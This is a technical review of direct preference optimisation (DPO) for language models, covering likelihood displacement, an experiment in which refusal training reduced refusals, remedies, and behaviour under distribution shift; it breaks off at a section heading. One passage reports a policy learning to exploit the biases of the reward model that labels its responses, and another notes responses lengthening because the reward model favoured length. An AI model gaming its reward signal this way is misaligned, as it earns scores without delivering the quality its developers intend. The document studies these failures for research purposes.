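Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, studied which responses gain probability when real models are trained with DPO. They define likelihood displacement as a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred responses while the training loss also falls. Displacement is benign if the responses that gain probability are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

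In their simplest experiments, the model had to agree or disagree with a statement in a single token. They first fine-tuned three models on the preferred answers, then trained each with DPO on one prompt at a time. The probability of the preferred token fell by between 0.21 and 0.96. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to as low as 0.03, but much of the lost probability went to harmless variants such as lowercase "yes". The result was worse when they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never". The probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most.

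The explanation lies in how a language model computes probabilities. The network turns the text so far into a list of numbers called a hidden embedding, $h$. Every token $z$ has its own list, the unembedding $W_z$, and the inner product of $W_z$ and $h$ is the token's score, or logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. When DPO compares two single tokens, the softmax's normalising term cancels, and training moves $h$ in the direction $W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}$. The logit of any other token then changes in proportion to

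$$W_z \cdot \big(W_{y_w} - W_{y_l}\big).$$

If the preferred and rejected tokens are similar, the subtraction removes most of what they have in common, and the remainder may point towards a token with the opposite meaning.

For example, suppose unembeddings have two coordinates, the first for disagreement and the second for plainness. Let "No" be (3, 1), "Never" (4, −1) and "Yes" (−3, 1). "No" minus "Never" is (−1, 2), so moving $h$ half a unit in that direction changes the logits by −0.5 for "No", −3 for "Never" and +2.5 for "Yes". Probabilities of 85%, 5% and 10% would then become about 30%, 0.1% and 70%. The step raises the probability of "No" relative to "Never", as the loss requires, but the model now usually answers "Yes".

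For longer responses, Razin and colleagues derived a measure called the centred hidden embedding similarity, or CHES. Let $H_w$ and $H_l$ be the sums of the hidden embeddings from which the model predicts the tokens of the preferred and rejected responses. Then

$$\text{CHES} = H_w \cdot H_l - \lVert H_w \rVert^2.$$

Roughly, the first term measures how much lowering the probability of the rejected response also lowers that of the preferred one, and the second measures how much training on the preferred response raises its own probability. A high score predicts more displacement. The derivation makes the simplifying assumption that hidden embeddings are parameters that training can adjust freely, so Razin and colleagues tested the prediction. They ranked the pairs in a standard dataset by CHES and trained models on subsets of 512 pairs from different parts of the ranking. The higher the scores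 in a subset, the more the probabilities of the preferred responses fell, and in the subsets with low scores they rose. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, a simpler measure of similarity, didn't predict displacement.

### Refusal training that reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues then tried to make two models refuse more often. For each unsafe prompt in a benchmark called SORRY-Bench, each model wrote two responses, and a judge model labelled them as refusals or non-refusals. They marked refusals as preferred over non-refusals and used a reward model to break ties. They then trained the models on these pairs with ordinary DPO.

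Refusal rates on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT, with similar drops on held-out prompts. Training for helpfulness can't explain the drops, because all of the training data was meant to teach refusal.

The models already refused fairly often, so both responses were refusals for over 70% of the prompts. These pairs resemble "No" and "Never". The reward model's ranking of refusals didn't cause the damage, since breaking ties at random gave similar results. Razin and colleagues also trained only on pairs of two non-refusals, which did the same damage.

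To remedy this, they trained on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores. They adjusted for length because the plain score tends to be higher when the rejected response is longer. The selected pairs were more likely to contrast a refusal with a non-refusal, and training on them raised the refusal rates. Keeping up to 15% of pairs worked about as well, but beyond that the refusal rates fell again. The filter therefore discards at least 85% of the data, which is a serious loss if the discarded pairs hold the only examples of some kinds of request.

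The experiment shows that DPO can make a model less safe on the prompts it trains on, even without an attacker, but not that it usually does. The models were small, and a developer would normally have pairs with more contrast. Razin and colleagues found no displacement when they used responses from a variety of other models, labeled by people.

Falling probabilities are common, though, and often harmless. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) reports that both responses lost probability in the small model Pythia-410M, while other outputs the model was already confident in gained it. *ACPO* (2026) found that, in models that process images as well as text, the preferred response's implicit reward rose early in training, then declined markedly after step 1,000. But *AIPO* (2024) reports that a variant of DPO improved a model's performance even though the log-probabilities of both responses fell. Razin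 and colleagues likewise think displacement is probably often benign in general instruction-following, because DPO works well there. A falling log-probability is best treated as a reason to check what the model now writes.

### What the reference policy restrains

DPO evaluates the reference policy only on the two stored responses in each preference pair, although people often describe it as keeping the model close to that policy. RLHF's KL penalty, which DPO never computes, uses responses sampled from the current policy, so it increases if probability moves to responses that are unlikely under the reference policy.

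In *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences*, Pipano, Sabach and colleagues (2026) altered the RLHF objective to penalise departures from the reference policy only on the responses in the dataset. They proved that this objective leads to exactly the same DPO loss. The loss therefore does not determine whether the penalty applies to all responses or only to those in the dataset.

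The altered objective even favours displacement. If $t$ is a response's probability divided by its reference probability, its contribution to the KL penalty is proportional to $t \log t$, which is lowest at $t = 1/e$, or about 0.37. The penalty can't be negative when summed over every response, but it can be when summed over only the two stored responses, and reducing both probabilities towards 37% of their reference values lowers it. Pipano and colleagues show that if some response outside the dataset has at least as high a reward, every optimal policy for the altered objective reduces both stored responses' probabilities to 37% of their reference values or less. Since the original objective gives the same loss, displacement is possible but not inevitable.

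Neither the DPO loss nor RLHF's penalty keeps the model close to the reference model on prompts absent from training. On the training prompts, RLHF's penalty also applies to responses outside the preference data, while DPO and similar methods have no such penalty.

In practice, a DPO-trained model usually still resembles the reference policy on unfamiliar prompts, because it starts from the same parameters and training changes them only slightly. A larger beta helps indirectly, since each pair's gradient shrinks sooner and the parameters tend to move less. But beta can't steer probability towards better responses because, as Liu and colleagues point out, it changes the scale of a pair's gradient and not its direction. And if the reference policy is already vulnerable to a jailbreak, staying close to that policy preserves the weakness.

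### Giving the margin a finite target

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO), which replaces the DPO loss with a squared distance from a target:

$$\ell_{\text{IPO}} = \left(g(y_w) - g(y_l) - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

With beta at 0.1, IPO's target gap is 5 nats, and widening the gap further raises its loss. At that point DPO would still widen the gap, with a gradient weight of 0.38. In an example with two responses, a uniform reference policy and annotators who always prefer the same response, DPO ends up choosing that response 100% of the time for every beta. IPO chooses it 99.3% of the time when beta is 0.1, 62% when beta is 1 and 51% when beta is 10, so beta again controls the distance from the reference policy.

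IPO still fixes only the difference between the changes in the two responses' log-probabilities. If the preferred response's log-probability falls by 10 nats and the rejected one's by 15, the IPO loss is zero and the preferred response is again 22,000 times less likely. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that infinitely many policies minimise the loss when the data leave out a possible response, and Razin and colleagues observed displacement with IPO too. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) notes that IPO's target is relative to the reference policy, so if that policy favours the rejected response by more than 5 nats, the rejected response is still more likely when the loss reaches zero.

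### Adding a likelihood term

A more direct repair is to add a term that falls as the preferred response becomes more likely. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, used

$$\ell = \ell_{\text{DPO}} - \alpha\, \frac{\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|},$$

where $|y_w|$ is the response's length in tokens and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the new term. This is the supervised fine-tuning loss, and its push doesn't fade as the margin grows. For a response of 300 tokens and an $\alpha$ of 1, it separates the first and last rows of the earlier table by 0.05, nearly three times the DPO loss that they share.

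Pang and colleagues trained Llama-2-70B-Chat on pairs of solutions to school mathematics problems, in which the preferred solution had the correct answer. Plain DPO made the preferred solutions less likely, while adding the extra term made them more likely. After one round of training with the extra term, the model solved 73.1% of the test problems, compared with 61.8% for plain DPO and 65.2% for imitating correct solutions without comparing them with incorrect ones. Imitation alone also raised the log-probabilities of the incorrect solutions, so both parts of the loss seem to contribute.

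In the example with three responses, the added term drives the probability of a to one, which rules out the policy that chooses c half the time. RLHF with beta at 1 would give a a probability of only 59%, but overshooting that is a much better error than choosing c half the time. Liu and colleagues also prove a guarantee for a theoretical version of this method if the data cover a good policy's responses well enough.

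The term raises the probability of one particular response to one training prompt, and any benefit on other prompts depends on generalisation. In the refusal experiment, the term prevented the drop in refusals but raised refusal rates less than filtering did.

Guo and colleagues restore the missing penalty instead. They treat all the responses outside the dataset as a single extra response, whose probability is one minus the total probability of the responses in the dataset. The loss then depends on the absolute probabilities of the dataset responses and not just their difference. But it includes only the total probability of the responses outside the dataset, so it doesn't depend on how that probability is divided between refusals and harmful answers.

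### Stopping early

Developers can also stop training before the margins grow too large, a standard precaution that Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues mention as a partial remedy for overfitting. Pipano and colleagues used DPO with a beta of 0.01 to train Llama-3-8B-Instruct to summarise Reddit posts, and had GPT-4 compare its summaries with those of the original model. The DPO model's win rate fell from 51.8% after one pass through the data to 45.0% after two and 34.7% after four.

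Their alternative loss, SquaredPO, uses a different measure of distance from the reference policy, with a penalty that is lowest when a response's probability is unchanged. Its win rate was 51.0% after four passes. Preferred responses still became less likely, though by less than with DPO. Pipano and colleagues ran the win-rate comparisons on one model and one dataset, and they proved only that their condition on the penalty is necessary to prevent displacement.

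Stopping after one pass would have avoided most of the loss in quality, but displacement had already begun by then. Of the preferred responses that became less likely during the first pass, 99.63% became even less likely in each of the next three. Early stopping limits how much probability moves but doesn't affect which responses gain it. Win rates on ordinary summaries wouldn't reveal a drop in refusals, so a developer who cares about refusals also has to measure them at each checkpoint to decide when to stop.

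## Evidence on distribution shift

Most tests of DPO under distribution shift find a moderate loss of quality, often about as large as with other training methods. The worst safety failures in these tests have more to do with the responses and preferences in the training pairs than with unfamiliar prompts.

### What can shift

The probability of a preference pair is a product of four factors, for the user's group $g$, the prompt, the two responses and the annotator's choice:

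$$p(g)\; p(x \mid g)\; p(y_1, y_2 \mid x)\; p(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x, g)$$

Any of these factors can change between training and use.

The mix of user groups changes if, for example, programmers wrote 90% of the training prompts and nurses wrote 10%, and a hospital then adopts the model. Nurses' prompts, which were rare in training, become the most common, even if none are of a new type.

In a prompt shift, the model receives a kind of prompt it was not trained on. For example, a model trained to summarise Reddit posts may have to summarise news articles.

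In a response shift, the prompts stay the same but a different model writes the responses. This happens during DPO training even if the users never change, because the policy moves away from the model that wrote the stored pairs.

In a preference shift, people judge the same responses differently. Adults may prefer a frank answer to a medical question, while the operator of a children's service prefers a referral to a parent.

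### From Reddit posts to news articles

The original DPO paper contains one test of a prompt shift. Rafailov and colleagues gave their DPO and PPO models, trained on Reddit posts, news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail to summarize. GPT-4 again judged the summaries. At temperature 0, where a model always picks the most probable next token, DPO's summaries won 36% of the time and PPO's won 26%. At temperature 0.25, which allows a little randomness, the figures were 31% and 23%.

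Rafailov and colleagues' test of DPO and PPO on a shift from Reddit posts to news can refute the claim that DPO always generalises worse than PPO. It can't show that DPO always generalises better, because it covers one starting model and one shift in one direction, and PPO's results depend heavily on how it is implemented. In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?*, Xu, Fu and colleagues (2024) raised a PPO model's score on introductory programming problems from 18.0% to 44.4% by changing details such as the batch size. DPO's win rate fell from 61% on Reddit posts to 36% on news, but the summaries it had to beat also changed, so the drop doesn't measure the damage from the shift. Rafailov and colleagues called the result initial evidence.

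Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift*, ran a similar test on a newer model, Llama-3.1-8B, with GPT-5-nano as the judge. They included group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a reinforcement-learning method that samples several responses to each prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. All the training data for the results in this table came from Reddit.

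| Training | Win rate on Reddit posts | Win rate on news articles | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 59.6% | 36.1% | 23.5 |
| Followed by DPO | 89.9% | 58.1% | 31.8 |
| Followed by GRPO | 62.6% | 58.8% | 3.8 |
| Followed by PPO | 44.3% | 59.7% | −15.4 |

The gap between Reddit and news performance is a poor measure of robustness, although Karouzos and colleagues conclude from it that DPO specialises too much in its training domain. On news, DPO scored within 2 points of the other two methods and 22 points above supervised fine-tuning, despite training on no news preferences. Its gap is large because it did so well on Reddit, while PPO's is negative because PPO made the model worse at the task it was training on.

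Data from the new domain helped much more than a change of method. Karouzos and colleagues had a larger model write summaries, which they marked as preferred over the dataset's own. DPO with these summaries had a 62.9% win rate on news when the training data came from Reddit posts, and 78.5% when it came from news articles. Since the same larger model wrote both sets, the difference must come mainly from the domain. A tenth of the news data was enough to reach 77.1%. However, training on the news data made the output more monotonous. About 10% of the resulting summaries followed the larger model's stock pattern, which opens with "The article discusses", compared with 0.2% of the summaries from models trained on Reddit data.

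### The implicit reward as a judge

RLHF trains a separate, explicit reward model, while a DPO-trained policy contains an implicit one. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared how well the two distinguish preferred responses from rejected ones under distribution shift. Their explicit reward model is a language model with an extra layer that outputs a score.

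Lin and colleagues trained both kinds of model from Gemma-2B, Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B on each of three datasets. Chatbot Arena records users' choices between two chatbots, HH-RLHF contains human choices between responses from an Anthropic model, and UltraFeedback uses labels from GPT-4. The researchers then measured accuracy on held-out pairs from the training dataset and on five other datasets with different prompts and responses. The table shows their results averaged over the three base models.

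| Training dataset | Implicit, same dataset | Explicit, same dataset | Implicit, other datasets | Explicit, other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 79.0% | 77.7% | 62.0% | 64.0% |
| HH-RLHF | 72.3% | 71.6% | 63.1% | 66.8% |
| UltraFeedback | 78.8% | 80.5% | 65.4% | 67.9% |

DPO's implicit reward and the explicit reward model both averaged about 77% on familiar data. On the other datasets, the implicit reward fell to 63.5% and the explicit one to 66.3%. The explicit model therefore fell 10 points under the shift, and the implicit reward fell about 3 more. The largest difference Lin and colleagues report is 7 points. The implicit reward's disadvantage is small but consistent, as the explicit model did better in over 90% of the comparisons on unfamiliar data.

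Lin and colleagues also tested prompt shift and response shift separately, using Gemma-2B. For prompt shift, they trained on the Reddit summaries and tested on CNN and Daily Mail articles. For response shift, they kept UltraFeedback's prompts but had two versions of Llama-3-8B write new responses, which GPT-4 labelled. The explicit reward model was more accurate in both cases.

The exceptions include the Gemma-2B model trained on Chatbot Arena, whose implicit reward was about 1 point more accurate than the explicit model on UltraFeedback and on Nectar, another chat dataset. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained six models on UltraFeedback and found that implicit rewards did worse than explicit ones when the responses were paraphrased or translated, but as well or better on mathematics and code. Their explanation is that an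 explicit model scores the hidden representation of the whole response, which is similar for two paraphrases. An implicit reward is a sum over the particular tokens, so raising it for one response may not raise it for another with the same meaning.

### Ranking well and writing well

When the test data shifted from Reddit to news, the DPO policy wrote better summaries than the PPO policy in one study, but its implicit reward was less accurate in the other. These findings are compatible because the implicit reward depends on how much training changed a response's probability, not on the probability itself. The implicit reward can therefore rank a correct answer above a wrong one even if the policy almost never generates the correct answer.

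Razin, Lin and colleagues produced an extreme case of this. They used DPO's loss to train the small model Pythia-1B to prefer correct answers to the problem of finding a route through a graph that visits every point exactly once and returns to the start. Finding such a route is much harder than checking one. The implicit reward ranked 99.3% of the test pairs correctly, slightly more than an explicit reward model did, yet the model never produced a correct route. They also proved that an implicit reward can separate every correct response from every incorrect one by a margin of $\delta$ while the chance of writing a correct response grows by a factor of at most $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With a margin of 1 and a $\beta$ of 0.1, that factor is about 22,000, so a chance of one in a trillion would rise to at most about one in 45 million.

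Conversely, a policy can write well but rank responses badly, because most of its writing ability comes from the reference policy. Ranking accuracy matters directly only when a developer uses the implicit reward to label new data. Lin and colleagues tested this with Gemma-2B. They sampled new responses, labelled them with either the explicit reward model or the implicit reward, and ran DPO again. After two rounds, the win rate against GPT-4's responses rose from 10.1% to 13.9% with the explicit model's labels and to 11.1% with the implicit reward's.

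### What the preference data must cover

The previous section showed that DPO can move probability to responses that appear nowhere in the data. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024), in *The Importance of Online Data*, worked out what the data must contain to rule this out. They assume that the reference policy wrote the stored responses. Their condition, global coverage, is that for some constant $C$, every policy $\pi$ that training could produce satisfies

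$$\max_{x,\,y}\; \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} \le C.$$

If training could produce any policy, the bound on DPO's shortfall from the optimal policy requires the reference policy to give every possible response a probability of at least $1/C$. The shortfall is then at most proportional to $C\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the mean squared error of the implicit reward on responses from the reference policy.

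DPO has no guarantee without global coverage. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses and the reference policy never produces the third. If beta is 0.1 and the implicit reward is 0.01 too low on each of the first two, their probabilities are $e^{-0.1} \approx 0.905$ times what they should be. The missing 9.5% goes to the third response, about which the data contain no information. The KL divergence from the reference policy is then infinite, because it gives that response zero probability.

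Real language models give every response a nonzero probability, so $C$ is finite. But if the reference policy would write some response only once in a trillion attempts, $C$ may have to be a trillion, and the bound is useless. The proof also concerns the worst policy that fits the data, which training may never reach.

RLHF needs less coverage because its penalty applies to samples from the current policy. Suppose the learned reward always lies between $-R$ and $R$. The reference policy has no penalty and a reward of at least $-R$, so the trained policy, which maximises reward minus penalty, must do at least as well:

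$$R - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \ge -R, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) \le \frac{2R}{\beta}.$$

The data then need to cover only policies within that distance. With $R = 1$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the limit is 20 nats, which is loose. Song and colleagues point out that a policy within the limit can still make some responses exponentially more likely.

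HyPO adds a penalty to the DPO loss, computed on fresh, unlabeled samples from the model. When a 2.8-billion-parameter model was trained to summarize Reddit posts, HyPO had a win rate of 50.5%, compared with 44.4% for DPO, and a KL divergence of 49 nats, compared with 69 for DPO. Both methods used the same preferences, so the gain must come from the sampling.

### Fresh responses with fresh labels

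Developers can also label the new samples. Offline DPO trains on a fixed set of preference pairs, iterative DPO collects new pairs from the latest model after each round, and online DPO collects them at every training step.

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning*, explain why online DPO should help. Training on a first batch of labels moves the policy closer to the optimal one. The next batch comes from this better policy, so it is more informative because it contains more of the responses that matter. To reach an error of $\varepsilon$, online DPO needs a number of labels proportional to $\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, while any offline method needs a number proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$ in the worst case. For an error of 0.01, these factors are about 5 and 10,000. The proof assumes a simple class of policies, large batches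 and labels that follow the true preferences exactly.

Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, compared the variants on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained separate models for mathematics, where a program checked the answers, and for chat, where a reward model chose the best and worst responses.

| Training | Accuracy on Math500 | Win rate on AlpacaEval (chat) |
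|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 47.4% | 27.3% |
| Offline DPO | 53.7% | 53.2% |
| DPO with new responses from a model updated every 10 steps | 57.2% | 81.6% |
| Online DPO | 58.7% | 83.1% |
| GRPO | 58.1% | 75.2% |

Online DPO matched or beat GRPO, which suggests that much of offline DPO's disadvantage comes from its stale responses rather than its loss function. Updating the sampling model every 10 steps worked nearly as well as updating it at every step.

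Other experiments had conflicting results. Xu, Fu and colleagues trained Code Llama models on programming problems. On the hardest set, plain DPO solved none of the problems and iterative DPO solved 3.2%, compared with 15.2% for supervised fine-tuning and 22.4% for PPO. Poor labels can't explain this, because the labels came from test cases and were almost always right. Instability might explain it, since Lanchantin and colleagues saw DPO training diverge suddenly and had to adjust the optimiser to prevent it.

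*CroCo* (2026), a study of preference training across languages, found that online DPO performed worse than offline DPO. Offline DPO peaked about 0.6 above the baseline, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 of it, apparently because the policy learned to exploit the biases of the reward model that labelled its responses. In *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), labels from a small model were more useful for stored responses than for fresh ones, which drifted away from that model's training data. Fresh sampling thus moves the response shift from the policy to the labeller. It works well when the labeller is a program that checks answers, and less reliably when it is a reward model trained on older text. Even in their successful chat experiment, Lanchantin and colleagues saw responses grow longer because the reward model favoured length, so they had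 to correct for length when choosing which version of the model to keep.

Fresh responses also don't address a shift in prompts. Song and colleagues' coverage condition applies only to prompts that occur in training, and generating new responses adds no new prompts. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained a model online on chat prompts alone, its accuracy on Math500 fell from 47.4% to 35.0%.

### Lost quality and lost safety

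Some shifts do little harm. Karouzos and colleagues tested a mild preference shift by training on questions from AskEngineers, a Reddit forum, and testing on questions from AskCulinary. Almost every method did about as well on cooking as on engineering. The DPO-trained Llama model tended to answer cooks like an engineer, explaining a roast turkey in terms of fat, smoke and fire risk. When the researchers told the judge to penalise answers in the wrong style, the model's win rate fell from 61.5% to 57.6%.

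Safety results vary far more. Xu, Fu and colleagues started with a Llama-2-7B model fine-tuned on general instructions, which gave safe responses to 41.6% of the test prompts. They then trained it on pairs in which the safer response was usually preferred. DPO raised the rate to only 55.4%, while PPO reached 99.5%. They suspected a distribution shift between the model's own responses and those in the pairs, which other models had written. Fine-tuning the model on the dataset's safe responses before DPO raised the rate to 71.8%, and iterative DPO reached 99.7% after two rounds.

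Stale responses were only part of the problem. Xu, Fu and colleagues also reached 95.8% without any new responses, by discarding pairs in which both responses were safe or both were unsafe. This agrees with the earlier refusal experiment, where pairs of two refusals caused the damage. The test prompts came from the same dataset as the training prompts, so DPO's failure and its repair both provide little evidence about unfamiliar requests.

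Karouzos and colleagues trained models on prompts about cybercrime and tested them on prompts about violence. Their safety score is the share of responses that an automatic moderation system doesn't flag. They conclude that refusals of cybercrime requests don't transfer to violence, but most of these models had barely learned to refuse. After GRPO, for example, Llama's score was 43.9% on cybercrime and 39.5% on violence. Refusals did transfer when the model had learned them well. When the training data used a larger model's responses to violence prompts as the preferred responses, every method except PPO brought Llama's score above 95% on violence and above 99% on cybercrime, which wasn't in that data.

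With the same recipe, supervised fine-tuning on the larger model's responses brought OLMo-3-7B's safety score on violence to 95.6%, but DPO then reduced it to 63.1%. Two other preference-training methods kept the score above 95%. Unfamiliar prompts can't explain the drop, because the DPO training data consisted of violence prompts. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO's contrast between preferred and rejected responses can overwrite what supervised fine-tuning taught, though it didn't do so in Llama.

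A preference shift can undermine safety even when the training method is not at fault. Lin and colleagues also tested their Gemma-2B reward models on the safety category of RewardBench, where guessing between paired responses would score about 50%. After training on Chatbot Arena, where users pick the answer they like better, the implicit reward scored 33% and the explicit model 38%, because both had learned preferences that often go against the safe response. After training on HH-RLHF, whose labels also reward harmlessness, they scored 68% and 74%.

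## Versions of DPO that guard against distribution shift

Several research groups have changed the DPO loss so that training minimises the worst-case loss over distributions near the training data. Wu, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, argue that ordinary DPO already has some of this robustness, because its KL term is mathematically a form of distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) in which beta sets the radius. Their result covers low-quality responses but not prompts absent from training.

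### DPO as robust optimisation over responses

Supervised fine-tuning data often contains poor responses, and a reference policy that imitates them is unreliable. Wu and colleagues call this pointwise noise. To model it, they replace the KL penalty in the RLHF objective with a limit on the divergence:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x \sim \mathcal{D},\, y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big) \le \eta$$

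For a given radius $\eta$, some value of beta makes the penalised objective have the same solution. Solving for the reward gives the formula from which Rafailov and colleagues derived the DPO loss. Beta and the radius are related by

$$\beta = \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}_{\pi_{\text{ref}}}[r]}{2\eta}},$$

where the variance is that of the reward over the reference policy's responses. A smaller beta means a larger radius. If the reference policy is bad, the good policies lie further from it, so the best beta is smaller.

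The equation is an approximation for small radii. In the earlier example, two equally likely responses have rewards of 1 and 0, so the variance is 0.25. With beta at 1, the equation gives a radius of 0.125, close to the optimal policy's true divergence of 0.111. With beta at 0.1, it gives 12.5, but no policy can diverge from this reference policy by more than $\log 2 \approx 0.69$. A smaller beta still corresponds to a larger radius.

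Experiments support using a smaller beta when the fine-tuning data is worse. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2-large to write film reviews, using only low-quality text, and then applied DPO. A beta of 0.01 worked better than 0.1. On HH-RLHF, the best beta fell as they added more rejected responses to the fine-tuning data.

The argument assumes that the reference policy closely reflects the noisy fine-tuning data. It also relies on the conditions under which DPO and RLHF are equivalent, including having enough data to determine the optimal policy.

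Even if all of this holds, "robust" has an unusual meaning here. In the objective above, the policy itself determines the distribution and is optimized to maximize reward, so there is no adversary. The mathematics is the same as for the adversary's half of a DRO problem, but the radius limits how far the policy can move to find better responses, not how bad a distribution it can withstand.

The prompts in this objective also come from the training dataset, whatever the radius, so only the distribution of responses to each prompt can change. A developer can therefore lower beta to compensate for a badly fine-tuned model, but changing beta cannot add a new jailbreak to the ambiguity set.

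### Dr. DPO and flipped labels

Lowering beta did not repair the damage from swapped preference labels, which Wu and colleagues call pairwise noise. For this they proposed Dr. DPO (short for "distributionally robustifying DPO"). Writing $\ell_i$ for the DPO loss on pair $i$, its loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{Dr. DPO}} = -\beta' \log\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-\ell_i/\beta'}\right).$$

The new setting $\beta'$ controls how strongly the loss discounts badly ranked pairs. At its default value of 1, $e^{-\ell_i}$ equals $\sigma(m_i)$, the probability of the recorded label under the policy's implicit reward. DPO averages $-\log \sigma(m)$, while Dr. DPO averages $\sigma(m)$ first and then takes the logarithm. A single mislabelled pair among $n$ can raise DPO's average without limit, but it can lower the average of $\sigma(m)$ by at most $1/n$.

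Dr. DPO's gradient multiplies each pair's usual push on the margin by a weight proportional to $e^{-\ell_i/\beta'}$. In the earlier dataset with ten bad pairs among 10,000, those ten pairs account for nearly 5% of the total push under ordinary DPO and 0.03% under Dr. DPO.

That is what a developer wants if the ten labels are wrong, but it is the opposite of guarding against a worst case. Although Wu and colleagues describe their distribution as a worst case, they choose it to maximise the log-likelihood, so it has the lowest loss in the ambiguity set. Dr. DPO will also nearly ignore the ten pairs if they are correct refusals of unusual requests, because a hard prompt can produce as high a loss as a wrong label.

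An older method, rDPO by Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan, requires the developer to know the probability $\varepsilon$ that a label was flipped. It uses the loss

$$\ell_{\text{rDPO}} = \frac{(1-\varepsilon)\,\ell(m) - \varepsilon\,\ell(-m)}{1 - 2\varepsilon},$$

where $\ell(-m)$ is the loss that the pair would have with its labels swapped. Averaged over random flips, this equals the ordinary loss on the correct labels.

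Wu and colleagues compared the methods on HH-RLHF with the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, swapping some of the preference labels at random. They measured the share of test pairs that the implicit reward ranks correctly, and how often GPT-4 preferred the model's response to the dataset's chosen one.

| Measure | DPO | rDPO | Dr. DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct rankings, original labels | 63.6% | 64.4% | 66.2% |
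| Correct rankings, 40% of labels flipped | 55.2% | 57.1% | 58.8% |
| Win rate, original labels | 54.4% | 52.2% | 56.7% |
| Win rate, 40% of labels flipped | 49.0% | 53.5% | 61.7% |

Dr. DPO came first in every row. Its lead with the original labels may mean that the dataset already contains many wrong ones, as Wu and colleagues suggest. Dr. DPO's win rate rose by 5 points when 40% of the labels were flipped at random. Random flips shouldn't improve a model, so small differences in win rate probably mean little here. The test prompts came from the same dataset as the training prompts, so the experiment doesn't test a shift in prompts.

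### What each method covers

The other methods differ mainly in which parts of the data they allow to change. Xu and colleagues proposed Wasserstein DPO (WDPO) and Kullback–Leibler DPO (KLDPO), named after the distances they use. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* introduces DPO-PRO. Ramesh and colleagues' group robust preference optimisation (GRPO, unrelated to the reinforcement-learning method with the same initials in the previous section) protects user groups that are rare in training. In October 2026, Jian and Yang combined several kinds of protection in TPO, the newest of these methods.

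| Method | What may differ from the training data | What the developer must supply, besides a radius or similar setting |
|---|---|---|
| rDPO | The training labels, flipped at random | The flip rate |
| Dr. DPO | The training labels | Nothing |
| DPO-PRO | The probability that people prefer each response | An estimate of that probability for every pair |
| Group-robust methods | The mix of user groups | A group label for every pair |
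| Mandal and colleagues' robust DPO | The mix of prompts | Nothing |
| KLDPO | The mix of training pairs | Nothing |
| WDPO | Any part of a pair, by a small amount | Nothing |
| TPO | The group mix, the prompts and the labels | A group label for every pair |

### The training steps of KLDPO and WDPO

In theory, KLDPO and WDPO guard against changes to the whole joint distribution of prompts, responses and labels. Finding the worst distribution exactly at every training step would be far too slow, so Xu and colleagues use approximations.

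For KLDPO, the computer calculates the loss on every pair, gives each pair a weight

$$w_i \propto e^{\ell_i/\tau},$$

and takes a gradient step on the weighted loss. The temperature $\tau$ plays the part of the radius, and a lower temperature concentrates more weight on the pairs with the highest losses. The exponent has the opposite sign from Dr. DPO's. In the example with ten bad pairs and $\tau$ at 1, those pairs get 88% of the total push. Two methods that both carry the name of distributional robustness therefore treat the same ten pairs in opposite ways. KLDPO is the better choice if the pairs are hard but correct, and the worse one if their labels are wrong.

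WDPO adds a penalty to the average DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{WDPO}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(z_i) + \rho\,\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big\lVert \nabla_{z}\, \ell(z_i) \big\rVert^2}$$

The gradient here is with respect to the pair $z$, not the model's parameters. Its length is the rate at which the loss rises when the pair moves in the worst direction. An adversary who can move the pairs by a typical distance of $\rho$ can therefore raise the average loss by roughly the penalty. Training with this penalty favours policies whose loss changes slowly around the training pairs. The loss has no gradient with respect to raw text, so in practice the calculation needs a numerical representation, such as embeddings. The approximation is good only for small moves. In the theorem behind it, the radius $\rho$ shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the dataset grows.

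Xu and colleagues prove that both exact methods converge, but slowly. With $n$ data points, the error in the parameters falls in proportion to $n^{-1/4}$, compared with $n^{-1/2}$ for ordinary DPO. Halving the error therefore takes 16 times as much data, rather than four times as much. They suspect a better analysis could improve this rate.

### Testing KLDPO and WDPO under a preference shift

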